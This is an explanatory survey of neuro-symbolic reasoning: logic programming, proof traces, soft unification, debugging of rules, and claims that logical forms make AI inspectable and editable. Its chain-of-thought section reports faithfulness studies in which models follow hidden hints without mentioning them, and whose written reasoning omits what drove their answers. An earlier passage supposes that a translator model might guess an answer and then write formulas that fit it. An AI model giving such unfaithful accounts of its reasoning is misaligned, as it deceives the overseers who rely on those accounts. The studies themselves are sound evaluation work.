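# Neuro-symbolic reasoning as a route to interpretable and editable AI: what logical forms make inspectable and what they do not

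## Formulas, proofs and the ways neural networks are joined to them

Neuro-symbolic AI joins neural networks, which learn from examples, to symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit formulas by fixed rules. The symbolic side is much older. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege proposed first-order logic, the language in which most of these systems write their formulas. In *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, Apt traces its use for programming to two papers. In 1965 Alan Robinson published a mechanical method for proving theorems, and in 1974 Robert Kowalski showed that certain formulas work as programs, because proving them computes an answer. A year earlier, in 1973, Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille had built Prolog, a programming language based on the same principle, to process natural language.

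### Facts, rules and the knowledge base

A simple company leave policy can introduce the vocabulary. Employees may take leave if they are somebody's guardian. Parents count as guardians, and so do carers. Ana works for the company and is both Leo's parent and his carer.

- F1: employee(ana)
- F2: parent(ana, leo)
- F3: carer(ana, leo)
- R1: parent(X, Y) implies guardian(X, Y)
- R2: carer(X, Y) implies guardian(X, Y)
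- R3: employee(X) and guardian(X, Y) imply may_take_leave(X)

The names ana and leo are *constants*, which each stand for one particular thing. X and Y are *variables*, which can stand for anything. By Prolog's convention, variables begin with a capital letter and everything else with a small one. A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or relation and takes a fixed number of arguments. For example, employee takes one and parent takes two. A predicate together with its arguments, such as parent(ana, Y), is an *atom*. A *fact* is an atom without variables that the system treats as true. The six lines form a *knowledge base*, the stored set of facts and rules from which a system draws conclusions.

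Each rule has a *body*, the conditions before "implies", and a *head*, the single conclusion after it. Logicians call such rules *Horn clauses*, after Alfred Horn, who pointed out their importance in 1951. Prolog puts the head first and writes R1 as "guardian(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y)". Kowalski saw that such a line can be read both as a statement about the world and as an instruction to prove the head by proving each condition in the body. The Marseille group arrived at Horn clauses without knowing of them. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), its members had simplified a general proof method to make it faster, and Kowalski then recognised that the simplification was justified for Horn clauses.

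Full first-order logic allows more than this. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a typical version, which builds formulas from atoms with "not", "and", "or", "implies" and "if and only if", and with the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). With the quantifiers written out, R3 becomes

∀X ( (employee(X) ∧ ∃Y guardian(X, Y)) → may_take_leave(X) ).

The sentence "every guardian is a parent or a carer" also has a first-order formula, but no Horn clause expresses it, because its conclusion joins two atoms with "or". Logicians define what a formula means using *structures*. A structure consists of a non-empty set of things and specifies which of them each constant names and which things, or pairs of things, each predicate is true of. Two formulas are *logically equivalent* if they have the same truth value in every structure.

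### Proving a query by hand

Suppose someone asks whether Ana may take leave. The query is the atom may_take_leave(ana). The *solver*, the program that derives conclusions by fixed rules of inference, connects this query to the six lines above by *unification*, which means finding substitutions for variables that make two expressions identical. For example, the atoms guardian(ana, Z) and guardian(X, leo) unify under the substitution {X/ana, Z/leo}, which turns both into guardian(ana, leo).

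The procedure compares the two atoms position by position. The predicates must be the same symbol with the same number of arguments. When a variable meets a constant, the variable takes that value everywhere it occurs. When two constants meet, they must be identical, or unification fails. So likes(X, X) does not unify with likes(ana, leo), because the first position sets X to ana and the second then compares ana with leo. Robinson's algorithm always either reports failure or returns what Apt describes as the least constraining solution, the *most general unifier*. For instance, given parent(ana, Y) and parent(X, Z), the algorithm sets X to ana and makes Y and Z the same variable, but does not assign that variable a value such as leo.

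*Backward chaining* starts from the query and works back towards the facts. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, present it as two functions that call each other. OR takes a goal and tries every fact and every rule head that unifies with it, since any one success is enough. AND takes the body of a rule and proves all its conditions in turn, carrying the substitutions from one to the next. For Ana's query the steps are these:

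| Goal | Unifies with | Substitution | Goals still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| may_take_leave(ana) | head of R3 | X/ana | employee(ana), guardian(ana, Y) |
| employee(ana) | F1 | none needed | guardian(ana, Y) |
| guardian(ana, Y) | head of R1 | X′/ana, Y′/Y | parent(ana, Y) |
| parent(ana, Y) | F2 | Y/leo | none |

R1 and R3 both use the letters X and Y, but a letter in one rule is unrelated to the same letter in another. The solver therefore renames a rule's variables each time it uses the rule, and the primes mark the renamed variables.

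No goals remain, so the query succeeds. Prolog tries clauses in program order, and when a proof attempt fails or the user asks for another answer, it *backtracks* to the last point where it had a choice. Here that point is the goal guardian(ana, Y), which also unifies with the head of R2. The new subgoal, carer(ana, Y), unifies with F3 under the substitution Y/leo, which completes a second proof. A *proof trace* records the facts, rules and substitutions used in a derivation. The trace of the first proof contains R3, F1, R1 and F2, and the trace of the second contains R3, F1, R2 and F3.

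A conclusion often has more than one proof. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) retell a textbook example in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. Mary calls if she hears an alarm, and either a burglary or an earthquake sets the alarm off. If both have happened, "Mary calls" has two proofs. Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019) point out in *NLProlog* that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their depth, since every rule might be used in the proof of every subgoal.

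The query may_take_leave(leo) fails because nothing in the knowledge base unifies with employee(leo). The failure means only that the query cannot be proved from the knowledge base, which does not state that Leo is not an employee. A solver for full first-order logic would leave open whether he is one.

### Words that mean the same and symbols that do not match

Unification compares predicates and constants as strings of characters. If the company adds a rule that father(X, Y) implies guardian(X, Y), and a clerk records dad(ben, mia), then the query guardian(ben, mia) fails. The solver reaches the subgoal father(ben, mia) and cannot match it, because "father" and "dad" are different symbols. *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning* (Chanin and Hunter, 2023) uses the same pair of words to show that symbolic logic is brittle on ordinary language because somebody has to add every alternative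 wording explicitly. Another rule, dad(X, Y) implies father(X, Y), fixes this case but not "daddy" or "papa". Relations in running text vary far more than single nouns do, as in Weber and colleagues' example of "is located in" and "lies in".

Neural networks handle such variation with *embeddings*. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word or symbol, and training adjusts the numbers so that similar uses get nearby vectors. One common way, which Barua (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describes for symbols in structured databases, is to train a model to predict the neighbours of each symbol. Symbols with similar neighbours then end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

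cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For an invented example in two dimensions, suppose father is (3, 4), dad is (4, 3) and invoice is (−4, 3). All three vectors have length 5. Father and dad score 24/25 = 0.96, while father and invoice score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Interpreting a score requires knowing its scale, because some systems rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, as Weber and colleagues do by adding 1 and halving. On that scale, father and dad score 0.98, and father and invoice score 0.5.

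### Four designs

Marra and colleagues classify 22 systems that combine logic with neural networks, and others have appeared since. Four designs matter here, and they differ in what the network does.

**A translator feeding a solver.** A language model translates sentences into logical forms, which are formulas with explicit predicates, variables and connectives, and a separate solver draws the conclusions. From "Ana looks after Leo" the translator might produce carer(ana, leo). Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, built a three-stage version. Asked whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock, one language model writes relevant premises in plain sentences. Another translates them into the language of Clingo, a logic solver, while a small program blocks every next token that Clingo's grammar forbids. Clingo then derives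 the answer. Other systems use theorem provers, or solvers that look for an assignment of true or false to each atom that satisfies every formula. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, define a complete translation as a formula together with a *signature*, which lists the symbols in use, a *labelling*, which gives each symbol's intended meaning in ordinary language, and a *theory*, a possibly empty set of background axioms such as "nothing is both a cube and a tetrahedron". Most translators in the literature output only the formula.

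**A network that estimates the truth of named predicates.** People usually write the rules in advance, and a network estimates from text or images how likely each atom is to be true. Suppose a network reads Ana's documents and gives parent(ana, leo) a probability of 0.8 and carer(ana, leo) a probability of 0.5, while employee(ana) is certain. Both proofs can hold at once, so adding 0.8 and 0.5 would count that case twice. The system instead calculates the probability of each combination of true and false atoms by multiplication, then adds up the combinations in which the rules yield may_take_leave(ana): 0.4 for both atoms true, 0.4 for parent alone and 0.1 for carer alone, which makes 0.9. This assumes that the atoms are independent. Because the calculation uses only sums and products, calculus can be used to trace an error in the final answer back to the network's weights. Training needs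 the right answers to the final query but no labels for parent or carer, so it can produce *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the answers are right but the intermediate symbols have unintended meanings.

This method can take a lot of computation, since m uncertain atoms have 2^m combinations of truth values. DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this kind, first compiles a logical record of all the ways to prove the query. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building that record in full. Its algorithm fixes one atom at a time and stops as soon as the remaining atoms can't change the answer. Once parent(ana, leo) is true, Ana may take leave whatever the value of carer(ana, leo), so the algorithm counts the whole 0.8 at once and then only has to add 0.2 × 0.5. On sums of multi-digit numbers with uncertain digits, it solved cases of seven digits and more on which ProbLog, the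 engine inside DeepProbLog, ran out of time. Logic Tensor Networks, which Barua also describes, give atoms degrees of truth instead of probabilities and calculate one connective at a time, with a·b for "a and b" and a + b − a·b for "a or b". For Ana this also gives 0.9, but the two methods can give different results. If p has degree 0.8, "p and p" gets 0.64, whereas if p has probability 0.8, so does "p and p".

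**One design trains a network to imitate rules and then extracts rules from it.** The network itself makes the predictions. One could take the records of many companies, add all the guardian facts that follow from R1 and R2, and train a network to predict those facts from the rest. The trained network contains weights but no rules, so a second program tries to recover rules from it. Researchers often use *graph neural networks* for this, which treat constants as points and relations as links, and repeatedly update each point's vector using those of its neighbours. A candidate rule is *sound* for such a network if the network would predict every fact the rule derives. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) states a stricter standard for a *faithful rule set*, which must produce the same result as the model on any dataset. The search can involve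 many candidate rules. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports 383,670 for LUBM, a benchmark of synthetic university data, and 56,169 for a benchmark drawn from the database Freebase.

A related group of networks is structured as rules from the start. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) names Neural LP and DRUM as examples. Neural LP stores each relation as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the relation holds between two constants. Multiplying the "parent" table by itself finds grandparents, and in general a chain of multiplications corresponds to a rule with a chain of conditions. Training assigns weights to the possible chains, and a program can then write out the heavily weighted ones as rules.

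**A prover that matches symbols by similarity.** This design keeps backward chaining but changes how unification compares symbols. In *soft unification*, different symbols can match, with a score, if their embeddings are close, so a rule about father can fire on a fact about dad. Variables still receive values as usual. Rocktäschel and Riedel built the first of the provers discussed here, the Neural Theorem Prover, and trained its embeddings so that known facts got high-scoring proofs and made-up facts got low-scoring ones. Weber and colleagues applied the method to text with NLProlog, which takes each pair of names that occur in one sentence and uses the rest of the sentence as the predicate between them, without translating it into a fixed vocabulary. Since any symbol might now match any other, the search has far more branches than in Prolog, so NLProlog discards matches below a *similarity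 threshold*, the lowest score it accepts. Chanin and Hunter's prover also has a threshold, and they note that their method becomes exact unification if similarity is 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others and the threshold is 0.5, so that father no longer matches dad.

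## The argument that logical forms make a system inspectable and editable

Designers often call neuro-symbolic systems "interpretable", a word with several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers used it without defining it, and distinguished two ideas behind it. A model is *transparent* if people can understand how it works. A *post-hoc explanation* gives information about a prediction after the fact, often without revealing the mechanism. Advocates of logical forms say they make a system transparent, and also let people find its faults, check it against outside requirements and change it.

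### Four properties

The leave policy illustrates all four properties. A system is *inspectable* if a person can see what a conclusion rests on. Ana's second proof trace, for example, shows that her leave rests on her job, her caring for Leo, and rules R2 and R3.

A system is *debuggable* if a person can trace a wrong conclusion to a faulty part. Suppose the file on another employee, Omar, contains the sentence "Omar looks after Mia's dog", and the translator writes carer(omar, mia). The system then wrongly grants Omar leave. A person can trace the decision to that fact, compare it with the sentence, and see that the translator made the mistake and the rules are fine. In a real example from *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini read five handwritten digits as 8, 0, 3, 7 and 1, and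 a program added them. The last digit was labeled 2, so the sum was one too low. The list of digits shows that the program added correctly and Gemini misread the last digit, although that digit did look more like a 1.

A system is *auditable* if a third party can check it against a standard. If the law extends leave to contractors, an inspector can read R3, see that it requires employee(X), and object before the company refuses leave to a contractor. The check is only as good as the standard, so *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) defines assurances relative to stated requirements, such as never entering an unsafe state. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses the law as the standard for checking the explanations that public agencies send to the people affected.

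A system is *editable* if a person can change a part and get the intended change in behaviour. If the company stops giving leave to carers, a clerk can delete R2. The edit works if the system then refuses leave to employees who qualified only as carers and treats everyone else as before.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an employee may be able to read the trace behind a refusal but have no access to the rules. Chiatti and colleagues therefore distinguish two channels, one for explanations from the system to the user and one for guidance from the user to the system.

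### The argument in its proponents' terms

Chanin and Hunter, whose prover judges social situations by rules of thumb, worry about the racial and gender biases that language models learn. They argue that with explicit rules, people can trace the steps behind a conclusion, vet the rules, and delete or modify undesirable ones. In their view, methods for explaining neural networks give hints about influential features but no direct way to change behaviour. They close by calling for reasoning that is "debuggable and editable".

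Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, generalises the argument. Yang argues that each run of a model should pass through several intermediate states that people can read without extra tools, and that a change to any of them should carry through to the later computation. In Yang's example, a program handles a customer's refund request, and one such state is the refund amount, which the company can check and correct before any money moves. Yang does not ask for the whole network to be readable, because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and requiring one concept per direction would destroy that capacity. Yang takes NLProlog as one template for this design because its proof steps are readable, though the similarity scoring inside each step stays opaque.

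*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), for example, turns 95 guidelines from a company's contract-review playbook into logical rules for non-disclosure agreements. One rule flags clauses that allow more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure of confidential information in writing. A language model answers true-or-false questions about a clause, such as whether it covers oral disclosure and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A solver then applies the rule to the answers, and the report includes the rule and the supporting text. During construction, each rule must catch a clause written to violate it. If it doesn't, a language model determines whether the formula or one of the questions is wrong and revises that part.

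PolicyGuard was right on 93.4% of 475 decisions. The same language model was right on 75.8% when given the guideline and the contract and asked directly. Calling every clause compliant would have scored 86.5%, so a better measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged clauses that break the policy with the share of violations that the system flags. PolicyGuard's F1 was 73.7, compared with 42.9 for the best prompting method. Over ten repeated runs, 97% of PolicyGuard's decisions stayed the same. Explicit rules evidently did not reduce accuracy here, but these scores do not measure how well the rules help a lawyer find or fix an error.

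*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes neuro-symbolic models as typically "interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the neural and symbolic components attach the same meanings to their symbols. Users can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and how, correct errors in the trace, and perhaps retrain the network to avoid repeating them. But such an explanation is faithful only to the symbolic computation, and does not show how a network arrived at carer(ana, leo).

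### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises, each of which can fail while others hold.

1. **The system computes its answer from the formulas.** A separate solver does this by construction, since it receives nothing else. Other designs use logic only in training, to penalise outputs that break the rules. The rules then influence the network, but no symbolic reasoning takes place when it answers. Rules extracted from a trained network raise a similar doubt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that they often approximate a model's decisions and do not describe its internal computation.
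2. **The formulas mean what the text means.** The sentence about Omar and the dog is a simple failure. A language model might also guess the answer first and write formulas that lead to it. The solver's proof would be valid, but the formulas would misstate the source.
3. **Symbols mean what their names suggest.** Reasoning shortcuts break this premise, for example if a network applies the label "carer" to anyone who shares a child's address. Stein and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained networks.
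4. **People can follow the formulas and proofs at the size in use.** Lipton denied that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.
5. **An edit has the effect that the editor expects.** Suppose a clerk reads the trace that contains R2 and deletes R2 to end Ana's leave. Ana keeps it, because she is also Leo's parent and R1 supplies another proof. All the other premises hold in this case.

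Marra and colleagues want users to act on what they read, but their two conditions mainly cover what the symbols mean and the size of the reasoning. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that an edit will have the expected effect.

The four properties need different premises:

| Property | Answer comes from formulas | Formulas match text | Symbols match names | People can follow | Edits work as expected |
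|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Debuggable | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Auditable | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Editable | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Inspection can show which facts a conclusion rests on even if those facts were mistranslated, but the symbols need accurate names, or the reader will misunderstand the facts. Debugging can work without faithful translation or accurate names, provided that someone can compare the facts in the trace with the original documents, because either error then shows up as a false statement. But debugging starts from a wrong conclusion, so it will not catch wrong symbols that happen to produce right answers.

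An auditor who vets the rules in advance has no wrong conclusion to start from. The translator may give the rules false facts even if the rules match the law, so an audit of the rules shows that decisions are lawful only if the translations and names are also right. A program can do part of the reading by checking whether the rules imply a formal requirement, but people still have to understand the requirement. Editing needs all five premises. For example, if the translator records some carers as parents, deleting R2 will not stop them from getting leave.

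### Comparison with feature attributions

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these numbers using the *Shapley value* from game theory. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each input causes.

Such numbers leave out the logical relation between the inputs. Ana is an employee, and the policy gives her leave if she is a parent or a carer. Let the output be 1 if she gets leave and 0 if she does not, and count a fact as false until the calculation adds it. There are two orders. If parent comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the output is already 1 and nothing changes. Its Shapley value is therefore

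½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

Now suppose that the policy required her to be both. Parent would then change nothing if it came first and would raise the output from 0 to 1 if it came second:

½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½.

Carer also gets ½ under both policies, so the attributions are identical. But if Ana stopped being a carer, she would keep her leave under the first policy and lose it under the second. This difference is visible in the formulas, which differ in one connective.

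Attribution scores can also be wrong about which inputs matter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models for which SHAP gives zero to the one relevant feature and non-zero scores to irrelevant ones. Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) this is partly because they compute different quantities. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports systematically different attributions for tree-based and linear models even when their predictions are identical, so the result of an audit based on attributions can depend on which of two equally accurate models a company chose. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if the features are collinear, meaning some can be predicted from others.

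Researchers also apply attributions to features inside a network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, as it judged whether texts were positive or negative. They used pairs of texts that differed only in a known piece of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.792 at locating sentiment the researchers had added and 0.520 at locating sentiment they had removed.

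Attributions are still useful because they apply to networks that contain no formulas, including the translator in a neuro-symbolic system, but they don't identify a part that someone could change. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, criticizes many methods for showing information about a model without specifying who should use it or how. Methods that intervene inside a network have had limited success. In a test on clinical errors, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that the best of four such methods corrected fewer than a quarter of the cases the model had missed, although the model's internal activations contained nearly all the necessary information.

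### Comparison with a written chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. It is the more serious alternative to logical forms because it resembles a proof but needs no formal language. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states that such text explains an answer only if information from the question reaches the answer through the written steps. If the model can also go directly from question to answer, the steps may look plausible without being the reason for the answer. A language model has this direct route because the question remains in its input while it writes, whereas a solver that receives only formulas does not.

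One common test inserts a hint into a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with public weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on work at Redwood Research, covers 30 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. However, many of the newer models reveal only a summary of their reasoning, and the scores depended heavily on which language model judged the text.

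Written reasoning that omits a hint is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still affect the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with chains of two to six lookups about invented names. They replaced the model's internal activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. The final answer changed to the one the new result implied in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they made the same replacement at a random position. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones.

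Results for larger models are also mixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from their activations. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the classifiers could identify the answer long before the text indicated it. On harder science questions, the text and the activations moved together more closely, especially in DeepSeek-R1. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models. On a sentiment task, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.1% for GPT-5.4. The low figure is weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the text, because another sentence may supply the same information, just as R1 still supports Ana's leave after R2 is removed.

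Written reasoning often affects the answer, but a reader cannot easily tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about checking for an error left that probability unchanged, while a similar-looking remark raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A proof trace, by contrast, lists only facts and rules that the derivation uses, even if another proof could reach the same conclusion without some of them.

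Written reasoning and logical forms differ most when someone edits them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes what can happen when a researcher changes a written step, for example from buying 3 more apples, which makes 8, to buying 7 more, which makes 12. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, correct the discrepancy, or continue with 12. A model can also silently correct its own errors. In an example from *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the chain gives the sum of 2 and 3 as 23 but then compares 6 with 5, the correct sum. A solver works from the formulas it is given, so it cannot ignore or correct an edit in this way.

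This advantage covers only the reasoning that the formulas express. Young cites Faithful CoT, a translator-and-solver framework that can also use Python code as its formal language, but notes that the approach does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where symbolic translation is infeasible.

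## What a proof records and how it helps find errors

### The contents of a proof

Ana's second proof, which uses R2, is easiest to read as a tree. Each conclusion appears above the atoms from which a rule derived it.

- may_take_leave(ana), by R3
  - employee(ana), fact F1
  - guardian(ana, leo), by R2
    - carer(ana, leo), fact F3

Anyone can check this tree without running the solver. Substituting ana for X and leo for Y in R3 gives "employee(ana) and guardian(ana, leo) imply may_take_leave(ana)", and those two conditions appear below the conclusion in the tree. The same substitution in R2 accounts for guardian(ana, leo), and the other two atoms are in the knowledge base. The tree records the inference exactly because it consists of the steps the solver took to reach the conclusion. If a bug in the solver produced a bad step, that step would match no rule.

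A proof leaves out the failed goals and backtracking that a full log of the solver's run records in the order they occurred. Prolog's standard debugger displays this kind of log, and *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) argues that programmers find it difficult or impossible to extract an answer's proof tree from it.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, made its reasoning easier to access through two commands, WHY and HOW, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program displayed the rule that required the answer, along with three properties of the organism that it had already established. Under the rule, if the infection had also begun outside hospital, there was strong evidence,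 scored 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the goal that this classification served. HOW moved down to the grounds for something already established. When the doctor used it to ask about the result of a staining test, MYCIN replied that the doctor had supplied the result and gave the number of the question.

A proof ends at such premises and does not justify them. Ana's tree contains carer(ana, leo) but not the reason a person or network added it to the knowledge base.

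The proof also doesn't record the reasons behind the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules summarized models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge could support them. R2 likewise treats carers as guardians without recording what the company wanted to achieve. Nor does the proof include other proofs of the same conclusion, such as Ana's proof through R1.

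### Locating a faulty rule

Suppose that F2 was a mistake and a clerk has removed it. Ana is not Leo's parent, and his parents pay her to look after him. The company meant the policy for unpaid carers, so R2 is too broad. The system still grants Ana leave by the proof above. A personnel officer can see that the result is wrong but does not know which part of the system caused the error.

Ehud Shapiro worked out a procedure for this situation in his 1982 thesis at Yale, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983). Programmers also call it *declarative debugging*, because it needs only the meaning of the atoms and no knowledge of how the solver searches. The debugger starts from a conclusion that the user has marked as false and asks whether the atoms below it are true. For Ana, the officer answers three questions:

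1. Is Ana an employee? Yes, so F1 is correct.
2. Is Ana Leo's guardian? No, so there is a fault in this branch.
3. Is Ana Leo's carer? Yes, so F3 is correct.

The atom guardian(ana, leo) is false, but the only atom below it is true. R2 has therefore derived a false conclusion from a true premise, and the debugger reports R2 with the substitution {X/ana, Y/leo} without the officer having to read any rules.

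Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, call a false node whose children are all true a *buggy node*. Every finite tree with a false conclusion contains one. If the conclusion has no false child, it is a buggy node. Otherwise, one can move to a false child and repeat the check until reaching a buggy node. The search can go no further than a fact, because a false fact has no children and is therefore a buggy node. In the case of Omar, who looks after Mia's dog, the third answer would be "no", and the debugger would report the fact carer(omar, mia).

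Shapiro used the method on a sorting program that returned the list [2,1] unchanged. The error was in a clause that moved numbers into the group of larger ones without checking that they were larger. As Caballero and colleagues retell it, the debugger finds that clause after two answers.

The procedure finds the faulty rule but doesn't determine how to repair it. The company could delete R2, add the condition that nobody pays the carer, or restrict the predicate carer to unpaid care and correct F3. Each repair keeps different parts of the rule, so no single part of it is the wrong one. *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (Drabent, 2023) states this as a general limit on how precisely such a method can locate an error.

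The method also depends on the error leading to a visibly wrong conclusion. If F2 had been true, Ana would have had a right to leave as a parent, and her case would not have revealed that R2 was too broad.

Large proofs create practical problems. One of Shapiro's strategies, divide-and-query, asks about a node chosen so that either answer eliminates about half of the remaining tree. With perfect halving, ten answers would be enough for a proof of 1,000 steps. But a single question can be very hard. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger for the language Mercury that produced a question more than 1,400 lines long while its user was debugging a compiler. They also report that debugging trees can take up gigabytes, and that the technique had still not moved from universities to industry. Drabent would rather let people explore the tree freely, start with the easy questions and take back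 answers.

Drabent considers it a more serious obstacle that users often don't know the right answer because nobody has decided it. For example, a sorting program may contain a predicate that inserts a number into a sorted list. The program's author never needed to decide whether inserting 2 into the unsorted list [3,1] should give [2,3,1]. Drabent proposes specifying two sets of atoms, those the program must derive and a larger set of those it may derive. The program is wrong if it derives an atom outside the larger set or fails to derive a required one. It may derive the insertion example but does not have to, so the debugger can skip it.

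A mistaken answer misdirects the search. If the officer believed that paid carers count as guardians and answered "yes" to the second question, both atoms below the false conclusion would seem true, and the debugger would wrongly identify R3 as the source of the error.

### Missing conclusions and contradictions

A wrongly refused request is harder to investigate, because a failed query has no proof. Suppose Ben works for the company and is Mia's father, but the clerk has entered only employee(ben). The query may_take_leave(ben) fails. The solver can provide only a record of its search, in which guardian(ben, Y) led to parent(ben, Y) and carer(ben, Y), and neither matched a fact.

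For every rule it tried, MYCIN recorded whether the rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it displayed the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and showed that the rule had failed because the organism was rod-shaped rather than round.

Declarative debugging can use the same kind of record to find missing answers. For each goal, the debugger shows all the answers the solver found, and the officer judges whether any are missing. The officer replies that guardian(ben, Y) and parent(ben, Y) should both have given Mia, and that carer(ben, Y) was rightly empty. The fault is therefore in the predicate parent, which lacks an answer although it depends on no further goals. *Correctness and completeness of logic programs* (2014) explains that the diagnosis cannot be narrower than a whole predicate, because one of its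 clauses may be wrong or a clause may be missing. Here the cause might be a missing fact or, if the company keeps adoption records, a missing rule that derives parenthood from them.

*Abduction* approaches the problem from the other end and looks for facts that would make the query succeed. Given a knowledge base K and a missing conclusion q, it searches for a set of facts Δ such that

K ∪ Δ proves q, and K ∪ Δ contains no contradiction.

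For Ben, both {parent(ben, mia)} and {carer(ben, mia)} satisfy this definition. So does {may_take_leave(ben)}, which explains nothing, so designers specify which predicates the search may use. The logic cannot determine which candidate is true. Abduction would also produce candidate facts for Leo, who would qualify for leave if he were an employee and somebody's parent. The officer gets a list of facts to check, and some refusals will turn out to be correct. Some systems skip this human check. Marra and colleagues describe *abductive learning*, which revises facts until they fit the rules and observations and then trains the network on the revised facts.

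Contradictions need another tool. The Horn clauses in the leave policy cannot contradict each other, since none of them has a negative conclusion, but full first-order logic allows rules that can. Suppose F2 is still absent and the company adds two lines:

- F4: paid_carer(ana, leo)
- R4: paid_carer(X, Y) implies not guardian(X, Y)

Now F3 and R2 imply that Ana is a guardian, while F4 and R4 imply that she is not. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a solver could prove both that Ana may take leave and that she may not. The set {F3, R2, F4, R4} is a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, which means that its four members cannot all be true but any three of them can. F1, R1 and R3 are not in the core, so the officer can ignore them while resolving this conflict.

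*VERUS-LM* (2025) uses cores to repair translations automatically. A language model translates a problem description into formulas, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the system treats this as a translation mistake and gives the model the core to guide its revision. The check misses mistranslations that cause no conflict, such as the one in the example of Omar and the dog. A core also doesn't show which line is wrong. Removing any one of the four lines in Ana's case would restore consistency, and only someone who knows the policy can tell that R2 is the line to change.

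### Proofs tied to source text

To check a premise, a person has to find its source. *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) presents a question-answering system designed to keep track of sources. For each passage that a search component retrieves, a language model writes a small Prolog program. The system stores the program with the passage, so every fact and rule in a later proof can be traced to one passage. The model also writes conditions without arguments, such as could_claim_married_couples_allowance. For each question, the system gives a language model only the conditions whose embeddings are closest to the question, and the model combines them into a query. Prolog then computes the answer.

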